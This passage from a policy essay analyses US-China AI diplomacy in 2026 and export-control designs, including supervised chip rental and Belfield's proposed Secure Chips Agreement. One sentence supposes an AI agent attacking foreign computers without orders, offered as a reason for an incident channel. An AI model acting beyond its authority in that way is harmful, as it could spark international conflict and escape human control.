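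Zhang thinks Chinese technologists used to see their American counterparts as colleagues but are starting to conclude that the Americans are driven by anti-Chinese ideology. If so, the two countries are losing some of the people who could explain each side's safety concerns to the other. But blog posts and comments are weak evidence of Xi Jinping's views, and the technologists are angry about Amodei's rhetoric as well as the controls. Zhang also says political analysts in Beijing have long looked for coordinated American plots. If those analysts would distrust an American offer anyway, the controls damage trust less than critics suppose.

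### What the talks of 2026 produced

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at all three of their summits between May and November 2026. The results were modest.

| Meeting | What the governments announced | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | New talks on AI safety | Any actual rules |
| New York and Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Who staffs the channel and what follows an alert |
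| Shenzhen, November | "Minimum guardrails", and human involvement in military decisions that use AI | What the guardrails are and how anyone would check |

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials saw a benefit in simply talking to China, because Washington would learn about China's advances and weaknesses. But Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, points out that Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in May without signing anything.

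The Trump administration held its first AI dialogue with China on September 20, as part of trade talks in New York. The official Chinese account contained only one sentence about it (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Four days later at the White House, Xi urged keeping AI under human control while Trump resisted new limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

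The incident channel was the most practical result. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. The governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A warning channel could help prevent a war if, for example, an AI agent attacked foreign computers without orders and the victim mistook the attack for a government operation. But by mid-November, neither government had said who would run the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

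After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

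The talks show that the controls don't prevent modest cooperation. But the talks are little guide to whether the controls would help or hinder a pause, because nothing announced so far limits how powerful an AI system either country may build. A warning channel requires each country to give up almost nothing and to place little trust in the other. Washington also did not publicly offer chips in exchange for limits on AI, so nobody has yet tested the argument that the controls give it leverage. Bessent treated the two subjects as separate, saying that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

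Shared fear of AI may do more than the controls to bring about an agreement. MacCarthy cites a new report from a Chinese-led committee affiliated with China's internet regulator. The report assesses the risks of advanced AI in much the same terms as Western researchers do. He thinks China is ready for serious talks on cyberattacks, biological weapons and human control of AI. In the earlier example, suppose both countries put the danger of racing at 30 instead of 10. Even without controls, racing would then be worth only 20 to each. China would need to be only 40 percent sure of American good faith to accept an equal deal, and the United States would accept one too.

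### Five designs compared

Washington has alternatives to both the present controls and free trade in chips. An alternative that is good for peace can be bad for AI governance, or the reverse.

| Design | Likely effect on conflict risk | Likely effect on governance |
|---|---|---|
| Present rules | Widen the American lead and leave China less to lose in a war | Slow China but offer it nothing for restraint |
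| Military limits with end dates | Make American aims look narrower, but may strengthen China's forces if the limits leak | Give up much of the leverage over civilian developers |
| Sales of monitored chips | Restore some dependence if China buys them | Show where chips are, but not what they do |
| Rented compute under supervision | Gives China something it would lose in a war | Lets outsiders check how developers use the chips and cut them off quickly |
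| Chips only for states that regulate frontier AI | Lowers the risk if China joins, but otherwise much like the present rules | Rewards regulation and binds the members too |

Pham and Scholten favor controls that cover only direct military uses and have end dates. Such controls would reassure Beijing most, but they would be hard to enforce because a chip that trains a chatbot can also train a military system. When older rules covered only military buyers, Chinese resellers supplied China's armed forces. An end date makes permanent hostility look less likely, but it also lets Beijing wait for the controls to expire without changing anything.

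Selling China monitored chips can restore its dependence on American chips only if China buys them, and it may refuse chips that Americans can track. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China might accept monitoring more readily under an agreement that also applied it to American data centers.

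Supervised rental could build on the November 2026 rule, under which American officials already review each foreign data center's license application separately, according to Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026). The rule now sorts customers by the location of their headquarters or parent company, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Washington could instead approve rentals on condition that the data center keeps records of large training runs, excludes military users and reports safety test results.

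Under supervised rental, China would use chips that stay outside the country, and it could lose access to them if it attacked Taiwan or broke the rules. But Chinese developers would have to let foreigners see some of their work, and Beijing would probably keep sensitive projects on domestic chips. Even so, supervised rental looks like the best option Washington could adopt without a treaty.

### Belfield's agreement on secure chips

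Belfield's plan is more ambitious. Each member country would require its developers to assess the risks of a frontier training run before starting it, protect their models from theft, report how they use large data centers, and test models before releasing them. A new International AI Agency would check that the national rules meet a common standard. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A country that did not comply could regain access by meeting the standard.

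The proposed agreement is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article III of the treaty forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, unless the material is under safeguards overseen by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield compares training an AI model to enriching uranium, since both need a scarce input and a large plant that is hard to hide. Chips may be easier to control in one respect, because many steps in their supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that suppliers monitor has between 6 and 59. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could start the agreement by themselves.

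The comparison with uranium is limited because a bomb needs about as much enriched uranium today as it did decades ago, while better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given AI capability. Belfield accepts that the plan would make much less sense if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs. His paper describes smuggling as relatively small, but Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025. The first steps would therefore be a registry that gives each chip a unique number, followed by random audits. Inspections of data centers would come later, just as the nuclear agency adopted its model agreement on inspections about thirteen years after its founding.

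Belfield expects China to stay outside the agreement at first because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to the export controls, and Western fears of espionage. Until China joined, the agreement would deny it chips much as the present rules do, but with published terms for joining. Belfield argues that this would make the agreement less antagonistic than the present controls. Beijing might disagree, because the same paper proposes a joint American and allied project for frontier training and leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase.

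China's history with the nuclear treaty is discouraging. It rejected the treaty as discriminatory for years and joined only in 1992, as one of the five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. The chip agreement offers no such privileged status. India never signed the nuclear treaty, which would have required it to forgo nuclear weapons, and went on to build them.

The United States would also have to regulate its own developers first. Belfield wrote while Biden's reporting requirement for the largest training runs was still in force, and he expected such rules to become stricter. Trump has since revoked the requirement, and he said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation of AI. The United States would probably not currently meet the standard it would be setting for China.
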